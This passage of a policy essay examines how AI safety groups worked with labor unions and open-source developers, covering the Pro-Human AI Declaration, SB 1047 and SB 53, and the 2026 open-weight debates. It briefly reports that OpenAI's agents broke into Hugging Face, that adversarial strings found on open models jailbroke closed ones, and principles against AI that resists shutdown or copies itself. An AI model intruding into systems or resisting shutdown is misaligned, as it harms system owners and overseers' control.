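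Many readers doubted that the employees wanted to slow down. One had talked to staff at the major AI companies and thought they were less concerned about safety overall than their managers. Another recalled people who left Google for OpenAI because they found Google too cautious. A third compared AI workers with police and fossil fuel workers, whose unions look after their members even where the public's interests differ. Defenders of the idea replied that workers without stock options share the risks of AI but few of the profits, and that secure jobs make it easier to report dangers. One also argued that a company that has to bargain with a union would probably be more cautious than one that doesn't, whatever the union's members believe. That seems too optimistic if both the company and the union want to go faster.

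The most awkward question came from a reader who asked how anyone could honestly persuade AI workers to join a union whose main goal is to prevent extinction if most of them don't expect it. Members normally decide what their union is for, but this union's purpose would have been set before anyone joined. To avoid the problem, another commenter suggested a looser association across companies that would not need to win a majority vote at each workplace, modeled on the atomic scientists' federation.

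Nobody in either discussion committed to start organizing. One commenter did suggest working with unions that had no obvious connection to AI. For example, members of an education union could refuse to pay for AI products until the companies met certain safety conditions. No such boycott followed, but a teachers' union later became one of the safety camp's most active labor partners.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

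The Future of Life Institute wrote its 2023 pause letter apparently without consulting the ethics researchers it cited. But in 2026 it employed one person for outreach to labor and another for religious groups, and on January 26–28 it held a meeting in New Orleans to agree on a statement of principles on AI.

In *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), Nguyen reports that about 90 people attended the meeting at the invitation of Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. None of them knew who else would be there until they entered the room. They included union representatives, conservative academics, church leaders, progressives who had recruited Bernie Sanders to run for president, and supporters of Donald Trump.

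The Future of Life Institute's event page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), lists organizations including MIRI and PauseAI's US branch from the safety camp, the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation and a group called Black in AI Safety and Ethics. The only union body listed is the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the labor federation's technology arm. In his biography on the page, an adviser at the progressive group Demand Progress says the group considers the tensions between AI ethics and AI safety "counterproductive for both sides".

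The Future of Life Institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky of the institute told Nguyen that this was deliberate, because she had seen corporate interests dominate other events through their size and money. This was nearly the reverse of Bletchley, where companies had places and most unions did not. But this meeting was also closed, and the institute decided who could attend.

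The institute released the final text of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on March 4. It has 33 principles under five themes. Some reports, including one in the newspaper Dawn, said there were 34, probably because the version on the event page prints the principle about honest claims of capability twice.

| Theme | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | An off-switch for powerful systems; no race to superintelligence |
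| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies; broad sharing of AI's economic benefits |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Testing chatbots for effects on mental health; labels on AI-generated content |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; rights over personal data |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives |

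The institute convened and guided the work but did not write all of the text. According to *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*, a report by NBC News, a coalition that included the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America drafted the principles over several meetings. The reporter disclosed having a fellowship from a center that the institute had helped to fund. Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' federation, missed the New Orleans meeting but took part in the drafting. She told NBC News that her union had talked a lot with Tegmark over the preceding months and had found that its own guidelines for AI in schools resembled the institute's views.

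The institute alone wrote the preamble, which warns of a "race to replace" people at work and in family life. The signers endorse only "the spirit" of the principles, so a union can sign without promising to lobby for criminal penalties, and a church can sign without taking a position on monopolies. In New Orleans, 94% of participants approved even the least popular principle.

The labor signers at the launch included the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Nguyen's article first listed the AFL-CIO itself, based on information from the Future of Life Institute, and was later corrected because the Tech Institute is a separate body. The distinction matters because the AFL-CIO itself had signed the Bletchley letter.

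The declaration's individual endorsers included Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the former Democratic national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Meredith Whittaker of Signal, who had criticized Geoffrey Hinton in 2023, also signed. By late November 2026, about 900 individuals, including the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, and 313 organizations had signed. Industry had been excluded only from the drafting.

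### What each side conceded

The participants met under rules that keep individual contributions private, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the bargaining. The best evidence of what each side gave up is what it wanted but did not get into the text.

Safety advocates compromised more on wording than on aims. The principles don't mention extinction or existential risk, but they include the conditional ban on superintelligence that the institute demanded in its own 2025 statement. They would also bar systems that copy themselves, improve themselves without supervision or resist shutdown, so people who wanted to prevent a loss of control over AI could sign them with few regrets.

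Labor gave up more, since none of the 33 principles mentions collective bargaining, layoffs, pay or the monitoring of workers. One is that AI's prosperity should be shared broadly, but it doesn't specify who should share it. Another requires democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming work, which could mean either a vote in Congress or a negotiation with a union.

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute addressed this by publishing a supplemental statement on the same day. It supported the spirit of the principles and added eight demands, beginning with stronger labor rights and wider collective bargaining. The others include copyright protection, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, and a voice for workers in AI research and development. The Tech Institute also would not concede that AI adoption is inevitable, and it insisted that AI has limits and does not replace the knowledge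 and hands-on experience that many jobs require. Its tone differs from that of the preamble, which describes a scenario in which machines take most jobs.

The federation was sensible to sign the common text and state the rest separately. Its officials did not have to persuade ninety people to support collective bargaining, and the evangelicals did not have to read a labor platform before signing. But most people who hear of the declaration will not hear of the supplement.

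Ethics researchers and civil rights groups would also notice that no principle deals with discrimination or bias, although discriminatory systems are the harm the ethics camp has studied longest. The text does cover privacy, liability and independent oversight, all of which help people who suffer discrimination. The word "discrimination" may have been left out to win conservative signatures, but that is a guess.

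Conservatives, in turn, accepted considerable government power over business, including independent review of some systems before anyone develops them. They also obtained a defense of family and faith communities, which AI safety documents had rarely included. Joe Allen, formerly of Bannon's program *War Room*, recalled quick agreement that nobody should leave lethal weapons to AI alone. The published rule is narrower, covering only AI systems that could control weapons of mass destruction.

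The declaration is close to an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept the same rule for different reasons. For example, a teacher may support its ban on chatbots that exploit children's emotional attachment because she sees pupils who would rather talk to a chatbot than to each other. A pastor may think that companionship belongs to families and churches, and a safety researcher may worry about any AI that learns to manipulate people. But a principle commits its signers to less than a law does, and they have yet to agree on the penalty, the age limit or the agency that would enforce the ban.

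Some of the absent groups may never have heard from the institute, so the absences don't show which groups refused to take part. Civil society groups also have coalitions of their own that safety advocates have not joined. DAIR, Data & Society and the Electronic Privacy Information Center signed a separate joint statement that the AI Now Institute published. Demand Progress's education fund, whose sister organization was in New Orleans, signed it too, but the Future of Life Institute and Encode did not. Groups that belong to both coalitions will probably have to make many of the introductions if the two camps are to trust each other.

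### What followed the declaration

Most of the activity after March was publicity. In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), Hardin, who handles press for the Future of Life Institute, announced that its "Protect What's Human" campaign would spend up to $8 million on advertising. The advertisements ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Because the institute is a charity, it could not use them to support candidates in the midterm elections. The campaigning organization Ekō opened a public petition, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), and said the people who wrote the declaration had asked it to help make this the largest public campaign on AI in history.

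The institute also commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely voters. Given a choice, 80% preferred AI with humans in charge, strong oversight and limits, and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. The result suggests that the declaration's themes are popular with both parties' voters, but it doesn't show that anyone would change their vote over them. The wording may also have favored the first option, since "humans in charge" is a much more appealing phrase than "lightly regulated".

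Weingarten's aim for the alliance was more practical. She told Nguyen that her union alone could put only limited pressure on lawmakers over child safety, but that lawmakers would be nervous if other unions, religious organizations and some conservatives joined it. This is a reasonable strategy, and it depends on the partners acting together again when a bill reaches a committee.

One attempt to unite left and right in a single organization failed quickly. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes Humans First, which grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, the group that issued a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by many leading researchers. In March 2026, Humans First gathered a few dozen New Yorkers in a church hall. Allen represented the right, and the organizers included a former leader of the left-wing Sunrise Movement. A month later,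 Humans First relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who had helped organize Trump's rally on January 6, 2021. Kremer said the alliance was a great idea in theory, but that left and right use different language and work in completely different ways.

Some Trump supporters then called Humans First a front for effective altruists, because early funding had come from Open Philanthropy. Kremer answered that the group had separated from the Center for AI Safety before she arrived and had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Safety advocates gained conservative support for one of their central demands, but lost an organization that might have appealed to both union members and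 Trump supporters. The declaration required much less of the same people, which may be why it lasted longer.

### Do safety groups support labor's bills?

If unions signed safety statements and got nothing back, the alliance would soon look like recruitment. Some unions had already supported SB 1047, the California AI safety bill, when labor asked safety advocates for support in the spring of 2026.

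The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, led a letter to Congress on workers and AI with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, We Build Progress and Workshop. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) includes the text and the list of signers. Forty organizations signed before the letter went to Congress, including the AFL-CIO, the Service Employees International Union and the Communications Workers of America. Encode also signed, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI rules and had attended the New Orleans meeting. The Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America signed only after the letter had been delivered.

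The institute signed too late to influence the letter's text, and its name arrived after the letter and did little for the first impression on congressional offices. The importance of the delay is easy to overstate, since organizations miss deadlines and the institute is still listed beside the unions. Most safety groups did not sign at all, including MIRI, PauseAI's US branch and the Center for AI Safety, which all had people in New Orleans.

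The signers asked Congress to put workers' rights and livelihoods at the core of any federal AI law. They wanted that law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further, and attacked President Trump's executive order against state AI rules. They praised members of Congress who had introduced bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and labor market data, without naming the bills.

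A safety group can easily endorse most of this, since it also tends to want strong state laws while Congress does nothing. The passage about floors and ceilings could cause it trouble later, because any signer that accepted the preemption in the draft Great American AI Act would have to explain to the unions why it had changed its mind. In this respect, the letter binds the safety groups more than the declaration bound the unions.

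Signing a declaration or letter still falls well short of working for a labor bill. If a state senator proposed to stop employers from firing workers solely on the recommendation of software, the unions would need witnesses for the hearing, someone to explain to legislators how the software reaches its recommendations, and money to answer the employers' advertising. Safety groups have technical staff who could explain the software, and the Future of Life Institute had up to $8 million for advertisements on AI. A signature on a letter that names no bill doesn't show whether they would help. Better evidence would be the groups' testimony, lobbying reports and spending on bills that don't address catastrophic risk. Judging by what is public about the declaration and the letter, safety groups have supported labor's principles but have not yet shown the same support for its bills.

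### Labor's own divisions

Safety advocates who want to help labor face the difficulty that unions want incompatible things, most clearly over data centers. In *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (2026), Bomey quotes Arthur Wheaton, director of labor studies at a Cornell University center in Buffalo: "There is no single voice for labor."

In September 2026 several construction unions joined AI companies and investors in a new group to defend data centers, the American Infrastructure Alliance. Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, reports that its backers were OpenAI, SoftBank, the investment firm Blackstone and Blackstone's data center operator QTS. Its unions represent electricians, plumbers and pipefitters, ironworkers, sheet metal workers and insulators. The alliance plans its initial campaigns in seven states, including Texas, Georgia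 and Ohio. It offers to agree on standards with state and local officials, and hopes in return to prevent moratoriums on construction. Kenneth Cooper, president of the electricians' union, said that blanket bans would threaten "good middle-class jobs".

The alliance thinks it needs a campaign because its own polling in Ohio found that 67% of respondents had an unfavorable opinion of data centers and 18% a favorable one. The numbers reversed when the pollsters mentioned promises of low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. But the poll gave respondents the alliance's best arguments, so the reversal is weak evidence of what people would think after hearing both sides.

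Other unions are trying to restrict AI. The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, want a human safety operator in every robotaxi and autonomous truck. The AFL-CIO is pressing state legislatures to stop AI from surveilling workers and from making health care decisions without human oversight. These positions can coexist with those of the construction unions, since an electrician can build a data center and still object to software that tracks her movements, but they conflict when someone proposes to stop data center construction.

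Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* reports that Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers and Weingarten appeared with Sanders at a press conference while he was seeking a moratorium on data centers. Shuler called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous". But after the federation's convention, she confirmed to Eleanor Mueller of the news site Semafor that she would not support a moratorium. She said the delegates had debated the question and agreed that data centers should go ahead with community support, fair payment for power and water, and union jobs. She also told Mueller that unions would try to make AI a driving issue in the midterm elections.

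The AFL-CIO would not support slowing AI down by limiting computing power, though a safety advocate could conclude otherwise from Shuler's speech. The declaration avoids this disagreement because none of its principles concerns data centers or energy. That helped keep labor in the coalition, but it also means the coalition has no position on one of the most prominent AI disputes of 2026.

The American Federation of Teachers has taken conflicting positions on AI companies' money. In July 2025 it announced that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic would fund a national academy to train teachers in using AI. The same union helped draft the declaration and helps fund the Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC that campaigns against AI industry money. Funding training is different from funding a senator's campaign, and teachers need to understand what their pupils are using. But a safety group that attacked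 everyone who accepts AI companies' money would be attacking one of its closest allies, and some safety organizations would have trouble explaining their own donors.

Given these divisions, safety advocates would do better to name the unions that back a particular measure than to claim that "labor supports us." They should also find out which unions a measure would hurt before announcing it as a victory for working people. Probably no union would object to a rule requiring human review before a company cuts off a patient's care, but a limit on the size of new data centers would put a safety group in conflict with both the electricians and the AFL-CIO.

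### How the norms fared

Safety advocates did best at consulting affected groups early. The Future of Life Institute talked to the teachers' federation for months before publishing the declaration and let the federation help draft it. This was a large improvement on the pause letter and on Bletchley, where the British government issued the invitations and safety groups are not known to have objected. The declaration does not mention collective bargaining, which suggests that consultation had limits or that labor officials chose not to press the point.

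The institute shared credit reasonably well. In its release, it listed the unions, churches and political groups that supported the declaration, and credited the text to several workshops. It quoted a conservative think tank and its own president, but no union leader. The AFL-CIO was listed by mistake, which made the institute's support look more impressive than it was, but the institute supplied the correction.

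The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's supplement now appears on the same page as the declaration. It sets out, in labor's own words, what labor wants and its doubts about what AI can do, which makes it easier to describe labor's views fairly.

No safety group in these episodes blocked a union's bill or bargained it away. Three groups went further and signed a letter opposing a federal ceiling on state laws. They have not yet had to choose between that position and a federal law they badly want, so it is unclear whether they would keep their promise.

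Safety advocates did least to accept checks on their own influence. Participants in New Orleans could vote on the principles, which gave people outside the safety camp some power over the text. Everything in the declaration received at least 94% approval, so it is unclear whether the vote ever stopped the institute from doing something it wanted. The institute also chose the guests, wrote the preamble alone and ran the advertising campaign. A union that disliked an advertisement could complain or take its name off the declaration, but it had no vote on how the institute spent the $8 million.

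## How have safety advocates dealt with open-source developers?

Safety groups and unions could sign the same declaration in 2026 because each could leave out its most divisive demands. Open-source developers are harder to cooperate with because many of them want above all to publish the weights (trained parameters) of capable models, which is one of the things safety advocates fear most.

Developers can't recall a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them. Safety advocates worry that people could go on using a model that turns out to help with biological weapons. Many developers value this permanence because no company or government can later withdraw the model, raise its price or restrict what it will discuss. Ngo called this quarrel the clearest example of the damage that an "us vs them" mindset does. Better manners would have helped, but the two sides could still disagree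 about whether to publish even if they understood each other perfectly.

### The case for withholding some models

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued for caution in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, that developers adapt to many tasks.) Several of the researchers worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization close to AI safety advocates. They accepted that open source had brought large net benefits so far, but worried about a small number of more capable models that they expected soon.

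Their argument depends on a difference between AI models and ordinary software. When a security flaw is found in a web browser, developers can usually fix it completely and send the fix to every user, so publishing the code tends to help defenders more than attackers. Developers can't fix a language model as reliably because nobody understands its inner workings well enough, and a user who prefers the dangerous version can ignore the fix.

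Publication also makes safeguards easy to remove. Seger and colleagues report that anyone could disable the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting one line of code. Someone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, without any company inspecting those examples first. People can also use open models to attack closed ones. Researchers used two open models to find strings of characters that made the models comply with harmful requests, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

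Computing costs offer little protection once a model is public. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train its largest Llama 2 model, but that anyone could run a 750-word prompt through it for six cents or less.

Seger and colleagues recommended that developers assess each highly capable model, rather than face a general ban on open release. Developers would withhold the riskiest models from open release "at least initially", until safety methods and society's defenses improve. In the meantime, they could release models in stages or give researchers and auditors special access. Seger and colleagues also wanted open-source communities to help decide which components of a model are safe to publish. They thanked Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, among others, for comments.

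### The case for openness

At the end of October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, Mozilla organized a reply to the growing support for restrictions, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which more than 1,800 people have signed. The signatories conceded that people can abuse open models, but argued that the same is true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called openness "an antidote, not a poison" for safety, and warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power.

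The signers included Biderman, the ethics researchers Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute. Yann LeCun of Meta and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz also signed. The ethics researchers could see openness as a check on large companies, but Meta, which published its models, was one of those companies. The signers acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models.

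The statement is more convincing about power than about danger. It calls the idea that tight proprietary control is the "only path" to safety naive at best, but Seger and colleagues had proposed several other paths. Scrutiny also helps only if someone can act on what it uncovers. If a researcher finds that a published model gives good advice on growing a pathogen and warns the public, the warning will also reach people who want that advice.

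Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, give a more careful account of the benefits. Open models keep one company from deciding what counts as acceptable behavior for everybody. A hospital can adapt an open model to its own work and run it without sending patient records to anyone. Researchers can repeat an experiment years later, which is impossible with a closed model that the company has retired. Kapoor and colleagues also admit that releasing a model's weights does not disclose its training data or the working conditions behind it, and that open models are unlikely to weaken the few firms that dominate AI chips.

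### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues wanted a common way to argue about the dangers of open models. They proposed estimating marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond what closed models or existing tools such as web search already create. If a model gives accurate information about a virus that anyone can read on Wikipedia, that answer alone adds little risk.

Their method has six steps. One of the cases they worked through was the use of AI to search for flaws in software.

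| Step | Question | Their answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what? | Hackers, small groups or states find flaws they can exploit. |
| Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open models? | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free. |
| Existing defenses | What protects people now? | Defenders run the same kinds of tools, layer their protections and pay people who report flaws. |
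| Marginal risk | What do open models add? | They knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models successfully for this. |
| Ease of defense | Can defenders adapt? | Yes. Language models had already improved a popular flaw-finding tool. |
| Assumptions | What could change the answer? | Defenders might lose their better access to the best tools, or fail to invest in using them. |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" found that open models added little cybersecurity risk beyond that of existing tools for finding software vulnerabilities. It found a real increase in risk from sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image generators could run on a phone, had made these images much easier to produce, and had already hurt people. The paper also applied its method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. That did not make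 the six studies wrong, but they could not show that open models had increased the danger.

The method is useful because it makes people state which comparison they are making. But it doesn't settle the dispute with safety advocates, because Kapoor and colleagues explicitly left out AI takeover and dangers nobody has thought of yet. They also warned that the method is not a complete guide to releasing a model, since it doesn't weigh risks against benefits.

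The two sides also disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing. A safety advocate can point out that a developer can publish a model later but can't take it back once it's out, so the developer should test first. An open-source developer can answer that delay also has permanent effects. If two or three companies control the best models for five years, they may become too rich and well connected for anyone to challenge. I think the right choice probably depends on the model.

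Events in 2026 gave both safety advocates and open-source developers evidence for their views. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack showed why people fear capable models, and it makes the low estimate of 2024 look dated as a guide to what AI can do against software, though the models involved were closed. When Hugging Face investigated, a commercial model's safeguards blocked its work, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. It turned instead to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which gave defenders a practical reason to want open models.

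### What developers feared in SB 1047

The dispute became a fight over California legislation after State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, an economic policy group.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyzes an early version of the bill, which applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or expected to perform as well as such models. Before training one, a developer had to determine whether it could rule out "hazardous capabilities", such as enabling a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does $500 million in damage. Developers that could rule these out certified this under penalty of perjury. The others had to adopt safeguards, including the ability to shut the model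 down completely. After harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, and up to 30% for later violations.

Two clauses especially alarmed open-source developers. The first was the shutdown requirement, which nobody can meet for copies on other people's computers. The second counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model, which made developers responsible for what strangers might turn their models into. Safety advocates saw this as the purpose of the clause, since removing safeguards is one of the easiest ways to misuse an open model.

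The early bill also contained things developers wanted. It set up an advisory committee on open-source AI and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and smaller companies. Even the Chamber of Progress, an industry group that opposed the bill, praised CalCompute.

### Consultation and amendments

In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), a letter to the start-up investor Y Combinator and to Andreessen Horowitz, Wiener wrote that he had published an outline in September 2023, five months before the bill, and that Y Combinator was among the first organizations he approached. He reported hundreds of conversations with supporters and critics, including open-source advocates, and complained that neither investor had yet sent him a detailed proposal.

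He also changed the bill. By July 2024 it covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train, which excluded nearly all start-ups. An amendment clarified that the shutdown requirement ended once a model left its developer's possession. The board overseeing the new regulator would include a member of the open-source community.

The bill's rule on modified models changed more than once. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, described a July version in which copies tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations still counted as derivatives of the original model. The bill later added a spending threshold. According to *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply by the bill's supporters to House Democrats, anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model would become responsible for its safety in place of the original developer.

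Suppose a company spends $150 million on a model and publishes the weights. If a second company spends $40 million retraining it for drug discovery, using enough computing power to meet the threshold, the second company takes over responsibility. If a criminal spends $5,000 stripping out the safeguards, he does not become a covered developer, and the original company may have to show that it took reasonable care to prevent this. The amendment was a real concession because it covered the first case, but developers were more worried about the second.

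The final wording was also odd. Read literally, the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the tuning cost more than $10 million. This was probably a drafting mistake, since the bill elsewhere required developers to test for the risks of later modifications, but a developer's lawyer could not have been sure how a court would read the definition.

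In August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face sent Wiener a letter, which Mozilla (2024) published. They thanked his staff for listening and applauded CalCompute, but objected that developers would have to give "reasonable assurance" against harms caused by other people. They pointed out that the maker of a word processor can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The final text instead required "reasonable care", which courts already apply in ordinary negligence cases. Mozilla still warned at the end of August that the bill could seriously harm open source.

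The developers objected to the duty itself. More meetings might have improved the definitions, but they could not have resolved this disagreement, because the developers did not think they should be responsible for what strangers did with their work, while safety groups thought somebody had to be.

### Supporters, opponents and the veto

The bill attracted a broader coalition than most safety measures. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed technology companies and labor organizations among its early supporters, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, and more than 100 actors, directors and other Hollywood figures urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. Anthropic wrote in August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

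Opponents included OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as people with much less at stake. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and pioneer of image recognition, argued that the bill would hurt academic and open-source work. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made a similar argument in a letter that the committee's Democrats published. She wrote that small companies use advanced models because large ones release them, and that a large company would naturally stop releasing them if it faced liability for other people's misuse. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports the same fear about Meta.

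Some of the campaign was misleading. Y Combinator's letter claimed developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a mistaken prediction would not count. From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, claimed it would "intentionally destroy the startup and open source AI ecosystems". Wiener told Fortune (2024), "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is."

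The bill passed the Senate 32 to 1 in May and received 48 votes in the Assembly in August. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

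Governor Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 never mentions open source. Open-source developers had campaigned hard and may have influenced him, but he gave different reasons. One of them, that small models can also be dangerous, could even hurt their cause. A law covering dangerous small models would affect many more open-source developers than SB 1047, which would have exempted anyone who trained a model for less than $100 million.

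### SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to help design what would follow the bill. The group's leaders were Li, a prominent critic of the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers, reporting of harmful incidents and outside assessment of risks.

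Wiener had introduced SB 53 at the start of 2025 with little more than whistleblower protection and CalCompute. The experts' report gave him grounds to ask for more, and he added requirements to publish safety information. He later dropped a plan for independent audits. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, early version | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 |
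|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10^26 operations, or with similar performance | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million |
| Main duty | Rule out hazardous capabilities or adopt safeguards | Take reasonable care, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model |
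| Shutdown | Required | Required for models the developer controls | Not required |
| Independent audit | Encouraged | Yearly from 2026 | Not required |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned | Planned |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called the new law a positive step. The three leaders of the working group also welcomed it. Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that the law took account of start-ups but objected to a state regulating how companies develop AI.

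Most of this change probably happened because safety advocates asked for less. SB 53 has no shutdown clause, creates no new responsibility for what other people do with a model, and lets a company publish the weights of a dangerous model as long as it discloses its safety practices and doesn't mislead anyone about them. Mozilla and the other open-source groups had objected to the earlier bill on these points. Large companies also found the law easy to accept because several of them already published safety frameworks. CalCompute and early consultation can't explain the difference, since both bills included CalCompute and in 2023 Wiener had also consulted people early.

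Cooperation still mattered in a narrower way. Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence, and it was hard for him to dismiss advice from a group he had chosen. Li's role as one of its leaders also made it harder to describe the resulting law as a plot against open source. The group's report helped Wiener go beyond his first, very small bill. But nobody can say whether the same experts could have saved the duties in SB 1047, because they recommended something milder. By 2025 lawmakers had also watched AI improve for another year, and Congress had come close to blocking state AI laws, which may have made a modest state law look better to people on both sides.

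Safety advocates gave up the power to stop a release in order to reach the agreement. If an official believes that a company is about to publish the weights of a model that could help make a pathogen, she can use SB 53 to check whether the company has published and followed its own framework. If it has, the law gives her no way to stop the release.

### Open weights in 2026

According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the argument returned in July 2026 because of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Reports followed that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models.

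Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models. It had 25 signers at first and more than 270 within two weeks, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. The signers argued that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" (quoted in Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic refused to sign.

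Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in a post that IT-Online reprinted as *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban" and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because the people who would misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted to keep advanced chips from China and to stop industrial-scale distillation, in which rivals train their models on American models' answers. He also wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. In the Anthropic version of the post, he worried that an attacker might quickly use a capable model to make a pandemic-level virus, while a defense would take years.

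Critics replied that Anthropic's proposals amounted to a ban on open-weight models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, added that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. Iaso (2026), a software developer, also treats the proposals as a de facto ban in the blog post *Anthropic posted cringe on main*.

Whether they are right depends on what a model must do to pass. Suppose the testers ask whether a skilled attacker could get help with a pathogen from the model after release. For a closed model, the company can rely on its filters and on monitoring its customers. For an open one, the testers have to assume the attacker will remove the safeguards. A closed model could therefore pass the same test that an open model with identical knowledge fails. This would not ban all open models, since those without dangerous knowledge would pass, but it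 could keep the most capable ones off the market. Amodei should say what the pass mark would be, because the developers' suspicion on that point is reasonable. His opponents also have interests of their own, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model.

Anthropic has products to protect, so its position can't be assumed to match that of the safety nonprofits. The closest thing the nonprofits have to a common statement is the Pro-Human AI Declaration. It opposes AI monopolies, as open-source developers do, but it also demands an off-switch, which nobody can guarantee once a model's weights are public.

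Technical work is more likely to produce agreement than another round of letters. In November 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University held a meeting on openness and safety, and Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* (2024) presents the resulting joint research agenda. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute reported that removing material relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data made the model much harder to retrain for that purpose. The method fails if an attacker can give the model the missing information, but it addresses the fear behind SB 1047 without requiring developers to keep their weights private.

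### How well the two sides treated each other

SB 1047 is a good example of early consultation. State senator Scott Wiener published an outline months before the bill and changed the bill after hearing from developers. Mozilla thanked him for this but still opposed the bill. Because Wiener is a legislator, the safety groups that sponsored the bill deserve only part of the credit. Seger and colleagues also asked people from open-source organizations for comments before publishing their paper.

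Safety advocates described their rivals more fairly than their rivals described them. Seger and colleagues set out the benefits of openness at length, while some opponents of SB 1047 frightened start-up founders with warnings of prison. This criticism does not apply to open-source developers in general, because the loudest claims came from investors and Mozilla's letter to Wiener was fair and specific. There is little evidence on how safety advocates shared credit, but Wiener acknowledged that concern for start-ups had led to the $100 million threshold and that Andreessen Horowitz had raised substantive points.

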